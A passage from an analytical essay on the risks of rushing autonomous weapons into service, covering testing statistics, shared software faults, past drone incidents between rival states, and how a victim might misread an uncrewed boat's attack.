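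Slow approval can also kill people. In 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A rounding error in the Patriot's timekeeping grew the longer the system ran, and this battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The Army had already written corrected software, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

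### How many trials are enough

Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target with probability *p* on each use. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers set a 95 percent upper limit on *p* by finding the value at which a clean run would be only 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean trials are still consistent with a failure rate of 1 percent, or 100 failures in 10,000 uses.

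| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still allowed | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate | Cost of the drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 1,000 | $1 million |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | $10.5 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | $105 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | $1.05 billion |

The costs assume that each trial uses up one drone like LUCAS, at about $35,000.

The true failure rate may be far lower than the limit. But a drone that fails on average once in 200 uses has a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, so testers can't easily tell it from a much better one. One failure in the 300 trials raises the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. If engineers then fix the fault, they have a new version, and strictly speaking the count restarts from zero. An army that updated its software every two weeks and wanted 300 failure-free trials of each version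 would need 7,800 trials a year.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the war. Suppose the drone never fails in clear weather but picks the wrong target one time in five in fog. If all 300 trials took place in clear weather and a tenth of wartime missions take place in fog, it would fail in 2 percent of its missions, twice the supposed limit. Simulators can run millions of trials cheaply and are good at catching mistakes in situations their builders thought of, but they won't reveal this problem if the builders left out fog.

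### When every copy has the same fault

A failure rate is an average, so it doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all together. If 1,000 drones each have a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day, and they fail independently, about ten will do so each day and the number will hardly ever go above 25. If the failures all come from one fault in shared software, triggered by conditions that arise on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 drones attack the wrong targets on the same day.

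Machines that share software can all fail at once from the same fault, whereas one sentry's mistake doesn't cause every other sentry to make it. In 2007 several US F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan lost their navigation systems as they crossed the International Date Line, because of a software fault they all shared, and had to follow their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. The F-22 had spent well over a decade in development, so a long schedule doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

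Haste increases the risk that a software fault will affect a whole fleet of drones at once. A careful military can install an update on 50 drones and wait a month before updating the rest, while a military in a hurry updates them all together and finds any fault only afterward. It could limit this risk by running different software on different parts of the fleet, but it would then have to test every version.

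### Did haste cause the failures on record?

The best-documented accidents with an autonomous weapon system happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot killed both crew members of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Patriot is an interceptor, not a strike system, and its crews could overrule the software.

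A British board of inquiry blamed the loss of the Tornado on several factors. The Patriot's criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles were too broad, and the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and had trained mainly for generic threats rather than false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the identification system had performed badly, that batteries knew too little about what else was in the air, and that crews had learned to trust software set up for heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. Testers would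 need three million trials without an error to show that the error rate was below one in a million.

Little of this was due to haste. The Patriot had been in service for almost 20 years, and the board said the identification problem had already shown up in exercises. The Army knew about it but hadn't fixed it. Haste may have contributed to the loss of the Tornado, because the battery was operating before all its communications equipment had arrived, and its crew couldn't easily consult headquarters.

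The US Navy's drone-boat failures of 2025 look more like the result of haste. Reuters reported that one boat stalled during a test off California in July, and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat being towed had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters's source blamed human error and software faults, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that in May more than a dozen boats using Anduril's software had failed together during another exercise and sat dead in the water.

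These tests took place shortly before Replicator's August 2025 deadline for fielding its drones, but the timing doesn't prove that the deadline caused the failures. They happened in exercises, which militaries hold partly to find such faults, and neither news report identified a test that the Navy had skipped. Anduril said that such setbacks were normal in weapons development. The failures concerned control and movement, not the choice of targets. They would be much stronger evidence against haste if the Navy had sent the boats on operations without fixing the faults.

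Older weapons offer clearer evidence. Before the Second World War the US Navy barely tested its Mark 14 torpedo with live warheads, mainly to save money, so submarine crews discovered in combat that it ran too deep, that its magnetic trigger was unreliable, and that its contact trigger often failed on a square hit. Each fault hid the next, and the Navy didn't fix them all until late 1943. More recently, a rushed schedule put faulty F-35 fighters into service. The Pentagon bought them in quantity while flight tests were still finding faults, and later had to modify jets it had already received. Neither weapon chose its own targets, so the case against rushing autonomous ones still rests partly on analogy.

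### The American rules and the people who apply them

Directive 3000.09 sets out how the Pentagon checks autonomous weapons. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the 2012 version aimed to reduce failures from causes including human error, coding mistakes and enemy cyber attacks. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of decisions and a working group to guide programmes through them. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If it can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must stop or request more input from its operator. Senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, unless it falls under an exemption, such as the one for certain supervised defensive systems.

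These are sensible requirements, but outsiders can't tell how well the Pentagon applies them. A spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. By August 2023 an official was saying that reviews under the new version had begun, but the department wouldn't discuss particular weapons (DefenseScoop, 2023). The Pentagon can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" (Human Rights Watch, 2023), when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest.

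The Pentagon has also lost many of the people who check its tests. In 1983 Congress created an operational test office so that people independent of a weapon's developers would judge whether it worked. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support, saying that the office duplicated other work. The armed services run most of the trials themselves, so the cuts may not reduce testing, but they leave fewer independent people to notice that all 300 trials took place in clear weather. The cuts probably don't explain the drone-boat failures, which began around the time of the order in programmes already under way. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

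Officials and senators agreed in 2026 that the directive no longer suited the pace of fielding, but they wanted different remedies. At a hearing on 19 May, Republican senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, replied that it "absolutely needs updating", because of what adversaries could now do and what the United States had learned in Iran. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Michael wanted the policy to reflect different levels of risk and to change more often.

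On 5 June, President Trump ordered a revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and for rigorous testing, but doesn't settle which takes priority when they conflict. A week later, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego also feared that adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents involving "hastily fielded systems" to turn host countries against American bases, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

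*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues by contrast that Russia learns from every autonomous weapon it uses in Ukraine, and that the United States should start experimenting in its own exercises instead of waiting. That is a good reason to test more, since exercises expose faults before the weapons are used in war, but a much weaker one for sending weapons into disputed waters before the exercises are finished.

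The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and no new version of the directive had been reported by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving ahead with an Autonomous Warfare Command that it wants operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Even the existing rules may have limited effect. In October, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, described AI weapons and other projects that did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. This is evidence of patchy compliance, but it doesn't show that any particular weapon is unsafe.

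The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would also create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators could use that record to compare rushed programmes with slower ones, which is hard to do from scattered news reports.

### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

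The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, which Perrow called interactive complexity. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several small faults combined, and a misleading indicator light helped convince operators to reduce the cooling water the reactor needed. Perrow thought extra safety devices might not help, since each adds another part that can interact with the others.

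Scharre applied the theory to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Autonomous weapons are complex, and removing the person who approves each attack makes them more tightly coupled. An enemy will also try to make them fail, and rival machines may interact in ways neither owner tested. Scharre measured the danger by how much damage a weapon could do before someone corrected it. A faulty weapon with a person in the loop might hit one wrong target before its operator stopped using it. One that selects its own targets might keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, and others of the same type might do the same. Scharre therefore wanted people to stay involved as a safeguard, even where the machine was usually better at the task.

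If Perrow was right, careful testing can remove only some of the risk, and haste matters less than how complex and fast a weapon is. Other researchers found organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews. The US Navy set up a strict safety programme for its submarines after losing the *Thresher* in 1963, and has not lost a submarine certified under it. That programme depends on slow, expensive checks, which are the first things states cut in a race. Perrow's normal accident theory is also hard to test, because he gave no precise measure of how complex a system must be before accidents become inevitable. The theory gives a reason to expect surprises from these weapons, but it can't predict how often they will happen.

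A common reply is that the problem partly corrects itself, because commanders and soldiers won't use weapons they distrust. Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, treat proof that a weapon works as a precondition for using it. Steckler expects trust to determine how widely forces adopt AI, and warns that deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing could discourage them from adopting it.

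Commanders' reluctance to use weapons they distrust should protect well against frequent failures but not against rare ones, because a commander who has seen 50 flights without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 6 percent. It also doesn't help when crews trust a weapon too much, as the Patriot crews did. And a commander who is losing a battle may use a weapon he distrusts because he has nothing better.

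Machines might also make fewer mistakes than frightened people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot with no need to protect itself can wait to be sure of its target. People often misidentify targets. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew had convinced themselves that it was diving towards them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded it climbing.

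The argument that autonomous weapons can do better than people doesn't justify skipping tests, because only testing can show whether a particular weapon does. A low average error rate could also hide the danger of shared faults. Drones with the same fault might make fewer mistakes in a year than human crews would, but make most of them in one afternoon.

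## How more machines in shared space produce more incidents

A faulty drone boat can cause an international incident only if it meets another country's forces, so the number of incidents depends on how often rival craft meet as well as on how well they work. The expected number of incidents (*I*) equals the number of encounters (*E*) times the chance that any one encounter goes wrong (*p*), or *I* = *E* × *p*. Insurers estimate car crashes in much the same way, from the miles people drive and the crash rate per mile.

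### Counting the encounters

Suppose two navies each keep 20 uncrewed boats in the same strait. Any of the first navy's boats could meet any of the second's, which makes 400 possible pairings. If each navy expands to 60 boats, there are 3,600. If the boats move at random, encounters also grow ninefold, and the number of incidents stays steady only if the chance of an incident per encounter falls to a ninth of what it was.

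Physicists use a simple formula for collisions between gas molecules that also works for boats. Suppose the strait is a square 200 kilometres on a side, two boats "meet" when they come within a kilometre of each other, and their typical speed relative to each other is 20 kilometres an hour. In a day, each boat sweeps a strip 2 kilometres wide and 480 kilometres long, which covers 960 square kilometres, or 2.4 percent of the strait. Each pair of boats therefore meets about 0.024 times a day. The table uses an assumed rate of one incident per 10,000 encounters.

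| Boats on each side | Possible pairings | Encounters a day | Expected incidents a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 9.6 | 0.35 | 30% |
| 40 | 1,600 | 38 | 1.4 | 75% |
| 60 | 3,600 | 86 | 3.2 | 96% |

The last column comes from 1 − e^(−*I*), which holds if incidents happen independently. The speeds and the incident rate are invented, so only the pattern of growth matters. If one navy triples its fleet and the other adds nothing, incidents triple for both.

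Real fleets don't mix at random, and how they are deployed affects how fast encounters rise. A navy may assign one boat to follow each rival boat, in which case tripling both fleets triples the number of pairs in contact. If the larger fleets spread over three times as much sea, encounters also rise threefold, instead of the ninefold that random mixing in the original area would produce. Twenty boats travelling as a swarm meet a rival patrol once, though the encounter involves all twenty. If uncrewed boats replace crewed patrols instead of adding to them, encounters may not rise at all. But random mixing can also underestimate encounters, because ships crowd into narrow passages such as the Strait of Hormuz, and a crisis draws both fleets to the same spot when their commanders are most nervous.

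Fleet size may explain little about how often military aircraft meet. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Annual Report on JASDF fighters scramble (FY2025)* (2026) records that Japanese fighters took off to meet Chinese aircraft 722 times in fiscal 2021 and 366 times in fiscal 2025, though China's air force did not halve in those years. China decides how many flights to send near Japan, and Japan decides which of them to meet, so either government can change the number of encounters without changing the size of its fleet.

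### What changes the risk of each encounter

Commanders can take more chances with a craft that has nobody aboard. Steering an uncrewed boat within 50 metres of a rival destroyer risks the boat but none of the commander's own sailors. An uncrewed boat can also make the encounter safer, because it has no crew to protect and its owner can order it never to fire first. Whether it raises or lowers the overall danger depends on the orders given.

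A ship's crew has no such freedom when a machine approaches. In July 2019 a drone approached the USS *Boxer*, an American amphibious assault ship, in the Strait of Hormuz. CNN (2019) reported that, according to the Pentagon, the drone had "closed within a threatening range" and the ship took defensive action to protect itself and its crew. The Pentagon judged the drone to be Iranian. Iran denied losing one, and its deputy foreign minister suggested that the Americans had brought down one of their own.

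Rivals may also be more willing to attack a machine than a crew. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, one of its commanders said that his forces had also been tracking a crewed P-8 patrol aircraft nearby and had chosen to spare it. He said 35 people were aboard, but the US Navy's version carries nine. *Iran said it could have shot down a US plane* (Browne and Bozorgmehr, 2019) reports that a US official confirmed a P-8 was in the area. The aircraft's presence is well supported, but the only evidence for why Iran didn't fire at it is the statement of a commander who wanted to look restrained.

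A crew aboard doesn't guarantee safety either. Iran captured ten American sailors in two small boats in January 2016 and held them overnight. Over the Black Sea in September 2022, a Russian fighter pilot released a missile near a British surveillance aircraft that can carry up to 30 people. Russia blamed a technical malfunction.

If attacking a drone provokes a milder response than attacking a crew, the attacker also risks less. President Trump said that a person aboard the drone Iran shot down would have made "a big, big difference", according to The Iran Primer. The absence of crews could therefore produce more incidents while making each one less serious. Whether the total danger rises depends on which effect is larger. Experiments on how people react to losing a drone, discussed later, test the second effect.

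Machines may also fail to answer the signals that pilots and sailors use. A fighter pilot intercepting another aircraft rocks the fighter's wings, and the other pilot is supposed to do the same and follow. A ship's officer unsure what another ship is doing sounds at least five short blasts on the whistle. A drone's operator may be watching through a camera with a narrow field of view, over a delayed satellite link, and software flying alone will respond only if someone programmed it to. Still, software that follows the collision rules every time could be safer than a tired crew. In 2017 two US destroyers, the *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain*, collided with merchant ships within ten weeks of each other, and 17 sailors died.

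No one has measured the combined effect of these influences, which also tend to move together with the number of encounters. If a crisis doubles the encounters and triples the chance that each goes wrong (*p*), incidents rise sixfold. Kempkey and colleagues, who multiply similar factors to study how small wars draw in great powers, judge only whether each factor rises or falls, not by how much. For uncrewed craft, even the direction of *p* is uncertain, because better software could lower it while bolder commanders raise it.

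### Seizures at sea

On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship took an American ocean glider, a small uncrewed submersible that measures water temperature, salinity and the speed of sound. An American survey ship, the USNS *Bowditch*, was about to lift the glider out of the water about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines, but the Chinese ship launched a small boat and reached it first. Everything happened within 500 yards, and the Chinese crew ignored radio demands to return the glider (Cronk, 2016, *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*).

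China's defence ministry said its sailors had found "unidentified equipment" and checked it to keep shipping safe (Fortune, 2016). This is hard to believe, because the glider was clearly marked and its mother ship was calling on the radio. The Pentagon called the seizure unlawful because the glider was a US naval vessel with sovereign immunity, which means no other state may board or take it.

China returned the glider on 19 December, near the site of the seizure. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman credited "quite smooth communication channels" between the two militaries, according to Lincoln Daily News' *China returns underwater drone, U.S. condemns 'unlawful' seizure* (2016). The glider had just completed a preprogrammed route, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016) reported. It could navigate by itself, but it was unarmed and had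 no way to prevent its capture.

Iran made a similar argument about navigation in 2022, after its forces seized American Saildrones, uncrewed sailing craft with cameras, once in the Gulf and once in the Red Sea. Iranian state media called the craft a hazard to shipping. The Iranian forces released them after US warships arrived. Saildrones follow a course between points that people choose, and these were unarmed.

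The newest case is less clear. In early December 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that their navy had seized a Corsair, an American uncrewed boat built by Saronic Technologies, during an operation near the Strait of Hormuz. They said it had been looking for the pilot of an American F-16 that crashed on 4 December. Militarnyi's *Iran Seizes U.S. Corsair Naval Drone Reportedly Searching for Missing F-16 Pilot* (2026) shows the boat on the Iranian coast near the village of Ziarat. The photograph is consistent with a seizure, but also with the boat losing its link and drifting ashore before the Guards claimed to have seized it.

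The search mission is plausible, since a Corsair helped rescue two American helicopter crew off Oman in June. Saronic markets the boat as autonomous, but it is not publicly known whether a person was steering it when Iran got hold of it. There is no sign yet of how the two governments will settle the matter.

### A shoot-down and a collision

In June 2019, Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a large unarmed U.S. surveillance drone. U.S. Central Command (2019) said that an Iranian missile hit it in international airspace over the Strait of Hormuz. Iran told the United Nations that the drone had entered Iranian airspace. An Iranian official quoted by The Iran Primer argued that parts of the aircraft falling into Iran's territorial waters proved this. That is weak proof, because a Global Hawk flies at up to 18 kilometres and its wreckage can land far from where the missile struck.

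Trump prepared strikes on three Iranian targets but called them off after a general told him that they could kill 150 people. He wrote that this was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone", DW reported. The two governments never agreed on where the aircraft was when Iran shot it down. A Global Hawk flies most of its route automatically, while a ground crew supervises and can redirect it. People chose where it flew, and Iranian officers decided to shoot it down.

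On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. The US military said the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it several times before one struck its propeller, which forced the operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. It said the drone had been flying towards Russia's border with its transponder off, had entered an area Russia had closed for its war in Ukraine, and lost height after manoeuvring sharply.

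Two days later the Americans released video from the drone. It showed a fighter releasing fuel as it closed in, a break in the picture, and then a bent propeller blade. The video is strong evidence of a collision, although it doesn't show the moment of contact. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone, and the United States resumed its flights without retaliating. The Reaper can carry weapons, but its crew were steering it remotely by satellite, and two pilots aboard the fighters did the dangerous flying.

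In November 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have captured an American MQM-170, a small propeller-driven drone, without firing at it. They said they had jammed it, taken over its guidance and landed it intact south of Qeshm Island. *Iran claims capture of US MQM-170 drone near Strait of Hormuz* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the Guards called it the eighth drone they had captured intact in the area. The Guards also said that the drone had been tracking their air defences. If the claims are true, Iranian operators caused these incidents by exploiting a control link, a weakness that more autonomy might remove.

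### Drones that cross a border

On the night of 9 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine. Dutch and Polish fighter jets shot down up to four of them. It was the first time in the war that NATO aircraft had fired at Russian drones over alliance territory. Many of the drones were Gerberas, cheap foam-and-plywood decoys that Russia uses to distract air defences.

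Poland called the drone incursion deliberate. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus said jamming had knocked drones off course. Jamming would explain one or two stray drones better than twenty. Poland asked for formal consultations with its allies, and NATO sent more aircraft to its eastern flank, but nobody struck back at Russia. Drones of this kind generally use satellite navigation to fly to points that people enter before launch, although investigators have found cameras and mobile-phone links in some. If jamming did send them off course, the incident was a navigation failure rather than a case of machines picking targets in Poland.

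Stray machines have become common enough around the Black Sea that forces have to deal with craft whose owner they may not know. Turkey shot down a stray drone in December 2025. Yaylali (2025) notes in *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone* that Turkish forces had already neutralised uncrewed boats and drifting mines from across the sea.

In autumn 2026, Latvian forces used the BLAZE interceptor drone for the first time after an unidentified aircraft crossed into Latvia near the Russian border, according to Militarnyi's *Latvia Uses BLAZE Interceptor Drone for First Time Against Unidentified Object* (2026). Militarnyi's *Latvia and Estonia Scramble Interceptor Drone and NATO Fighter Jets* (2026) reports that they launched an interceptor again on the night of 27 November, while NATO fighters took off in Latvia and Estonia. The interceptors are defensive, but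 these flights are an early example of two uncrewed craft from opposing camps sharing airspace, with no pilot aboard either to observe the other.

### Japan's scrambles

Japan's fighters have met Chinese drones many times without a reported collision or shot. They scrambled against drones four times in fiscal 2021 and eight times in fiscal 2022, according to The Diplomat (2023). Arab News (2025) reported that the number was nine in fiscal 2023 and rose to 30 in fiscal 2024. The Diplomat's *Japanese Fighter Jets Scrambled 30 Times Against Chinese Military Drones in FY2024* (2025) reports that 17 of those 30 drones, some of which Japan only presumed to be Chinese, flew out and back between Taiwan and Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island.

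Newer figures do not show a steady rise in announced drone flights. The ministry's Japanese-language report for fiscal 2025, *２０２５年度（令和７年度）緊急発進実施状況について* (2026), lists 20 Chinese or presumed Chinese drones among the unusual flights the ministry announced, 18 of them between April and September. *２０２６年度上半期までの緊急発進実施状況について* (2026) lists only two for the same months of 2026, while scrambles against Chinese aircraft of all kinds rose from 198 to 285.

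China may have sent fewer drones, or officials may have announced fewer of them. But the flights haven't stopped. The ministry reported in *中国機の動向について* (2026) that Japan scrambled fighters on 11 November 2026 when two more drones passed Yonaguni.

China treats these drone flights as ordinary military flights, while Japan protests that Chinese activity around its islands is growing. There has been no other dispute to settle. The drones Japan has identified include the TB-001 and GJ-2, which can carry weapons and be flown remotely by ground crews. There is no public information on how much of each flight is automatic, but there is no sign that any of the drones was choosing targets.

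The most dangerous encounter in Japan's recent reports involved only crewed aircraft. In December 2025, Chinese J-15 fighters from an aircraft carrier repeatedly pointed their radars at Japanese F-15s, an act that pilots can take as preparation to fire.

### Whether any machine chose to attack

No public evidence shows that any of these incidents began with a machine's own decision to attack. People decided to seize the glider, shoot down the Global Hawk and fly into the Reaper's path, and people had set the routes of the drones over Poland. These cases are good evidence of how governments treat uncrewed craft, but almost no evidence of how an autonomous strike system behaves near a rival.

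The most commonly cited example comes from Libya. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces there had hunted down retreating fighters with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, and that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had selected and hit anyone by itself. Even if one did, the forces using it had sent it to attack an enemy in a civil war, which is very different from an unplanned clash between major powers.

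The absence of such cases is not very reassuring. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) reports analysts' worry that AI-enabled systems will fail in unpredictable ways and cause uncontrolled escalation. That worry can't be tested against the record yet, because few weapons with permission to choose their own targets patrol near a rival in peacetime. Japan's figures add up to roughly 75 encounters with drones, with no reported collision or shooting. By the same arithmetic as for weapons trials, the true rate of such incidents could still be up to 4 percent per encounter. There isn't even a record of that size for autonomous weapons.

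Outsiders might not be able to tell whether an autonomous boat had fired by mistake. If it had, its government could say that an officer had ordered the attack, to avoid admitting that it had lost control of a weapon. A government could also blame the software for an attack it had ordered.

### What a useful count would record

Nobody publishes a count of autonomous weapons incidents that could show a trend. Journalists favour dramatic cases, and governments publicise the ones that make a rival look bad. The Pentagon said in October 2023 that Chinese pilots had made more than 180 risky intercepts of US aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Without the number of ordinary intercepts, that figure can't show whether Chinese pilots were flying more dangerously or meeting American aircraft more often.

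To estimate *p*, researchers would need a record of every encounter, including uneventful ones, under a fixed definition such as an approach within a kilometre. For each encounter, they would need to know the distance of closest approach, each craft's software version, whether it had permission to fire, and how it was being controlled at the time, since a boat can switch from remote piloting to autonomy during a patrol. California collects some comparable data on self-driving cars by requiring companies that test them to report collisions and miles driven.

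Near misses are essential for detecting changes in risk because serious incidents are so rare. Suppose a strait has four incidents one year and eight the next, with the same number of encounters each year. If the 12 incidents fell at random across the two years, they would split at least that unevenly almost 40 percent of the time, so the doubling could easily be due to chance. If there were 40 near misses one year and 80 the next, chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in a thousand times.

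Militaries will be reluctant to share such records, because a list of when a boat may fire by itself would show a rival how to beat it. They could publish yearly totals after a delay and keep the details secret. The log of failures and near misses in the Senate's draft defence bill would be a start, but it would cover only American weapons. Japan already publishes the closest thing to a count of encounters, since it reports scrambles whether or not anything goes wrong. But a Japanese pilot can't see how much of a drone's flight is under a person's control, so China would have to supply that information.

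## How one side misreads what the other's machine did

Suppose an uncrewed Chinese boat on patrol near Taiwan fires a missile at an American destroyer and kills three sailors. The destroyer's crew know whose boat fired but not why, and the boat has nobody aboard they could question.

The attack has four possible explanations. Chinese commanders may have ordered it. They may instead have given the boat a standing rule that the destroyer triggered, such as firing on any warship that comes within two kilometres and points a fire-control radar at it. The boat may have malfunctioned and misidentified the destroyer. Or a third party may have interfered, for example by sending false navigation signals or breaking into the boat's control network.

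The right response depends on the explanation. If Beijing ordered the attack, more missiles may be on the way, and the captain has good reason to fire on other Chinese boats nearby. If the boat followed a standing rule, American ships could avoid a repeat by staying three kilometres away while Washington protests. If the boat malfunctioned, the United States would want China to recall its boats and pay compensation. If a third party caused the shot, retaliating against China would punish the wrong country and might be what the culprit wanted.

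A shot fired under a standing rule is the hardest case to judge. The government that approved the rule months earlier is responsible for the deaths, but nobody in it chose this target or wanted a fight that day. American officials could reasonably call the shot an attack, and Chinese officials could reasonably call it an accident.

### What the evidence is and how long it takes

The times in this table are rough guesses.

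| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Time to gather it |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders ordered it | Other Chinese forces attack or move into position; intercepted orders | Minutes for movements, hours or days for intercepts |
| A standing rule permitted it | Similar boats reacted the same way before; a spy or defector reveals the rules | Weeks or months |
| The boat malfunctioned | It moved erratically; others of its type did too; its memory survived | Minutes for movements, weeks for a wreck |
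| A third party interfered | Nearby ships recorded false satellite signals; investigators find traces of a break-in | Hours for signals, months for a break-in |

The captain may have a minute before a second missile arrives, with only the ship's own sensor records to go on. In the worst cases, national leaders might not have much longer. US and Chinese security experts have warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, either government could have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). A missile fired at one destroyer is a much smaller threat, so officials should be able to take hours or days to assess it unless they expect further attacks.

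Identifying who carried out an attack can take weeks. After the South Korean corvette *Cheonan* sank in March 2010, killing 46 sailors, searchers took seven weeks to find parts of the torpedo, and investigators blamed North Korea a few days later. North Korea still denies responsibility. Western governments took almost eleven weeks to publicly blame Russia for the cyber attack that cut off satellite modems in Ukraine in February 2022.

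The boat's owner has the best evidence. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. If an American boat had fired, Pentagon engineers should be able to work out why, provided its data survived, but Chinese investigators would have to rely on the Pentagon's account.

The two sides could also mean different things by "accident". As quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 directive defines an "unintended engagement" by whether the operators intended to target what the weapon damaged, and lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes. Under that definition, a malfunction and a spoofed signal can both lead to an unintended engagement, though the victim needs to tell them apart. A shot that followed a standing rule might not count as unintended.

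### Why reliability makes a shot look deliberate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show how much a single shot should change American minds. Suppose that, during a tense week, US officials see a 5 percent chance that China intends to attack, and a 90 percent chance that the boat will fire if it does. Let *q* be the chance that the boat fires when nobody intends an attack, because of a standing rule, a malfunction or interference. Once it has fired, the chance that China intended an attack is

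(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × *q*)

If the boat is reliable and *q* is 1 percent, the probability that the shot was an attack is 0.045/0.0545, or about 83 percent. If the boat is unreliable and *q* is 10 percent, the probability falls to 0.045/0.14, or about 32 percent, so the same shot looks more like an accident.

Reliable boats also fire by accident less often, so the total danger depends on both effects. The next table shows 1,000 hypothetical weeks like this one, with a victim that retaliates whenever it thinks an attack was more likely than not.

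| Chance of an unintended shot (*q*) | Unintended shots in 1,000 crises | Belief that a given shot was intended | Unintended shots that lead to retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 32% | 0 |
| 4% | 38 | 54% | 38 |
| 1% | about 10 | 83% | about 10 |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 98% | about 1 |

Cutting the boats' chance of an unintended shot from 10 percent to 4 percent makes things worse, because the victim stops assuming that a shot was an accident while accidents are still common. Any reduction below 4 percent helps. The boats with a 10 percent chance aren't safe either, since they kill people by accident 95 times and their owner could carry out a deliberate attack and plausibly blame the software.

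How a victim reacts to an unintended shot depends on how reliable it thinks the boats are. If their true error rate is 10 percent, which produces 95 unintended shots, but the victim believes the rate is 1 percent, it retaliates for all 95. A military that rushes a weapon into service and then boasts about how well it works creates this mismatch. Admitting failures would make later accidents easier to believe, but few militaries want to advertise that their weapons don't work.

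How likely an attack seemed before the shot matters as much as the boat's reliability. On a routine patrol in a quiet year, the chance that China intends an attack might be one in 100,000. If the boat had a one in 10,000 chance of firing unintentionally, the Americans should think it only 8 percent likely that a shot was intended. In a crisis where an attack already seemed 20 percent likely, a shot from a boat with a 10 percent chance of firing unintentionally should raise that estimate to 69 percent.

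Shared software makes the problem worse. Suppose two Chinese boats fire within a minute of each other. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of firing unintentionally, both would do so only once in 10,000 times, and the Americans could be more than 99 percent sure that China meant to fire. But if a single fault in the boats' shared software would make both fire, the Americans could be only about 81 percent sure. An observer who doesn't know that the boats share software would mistake a common fault for a coordinated attack.

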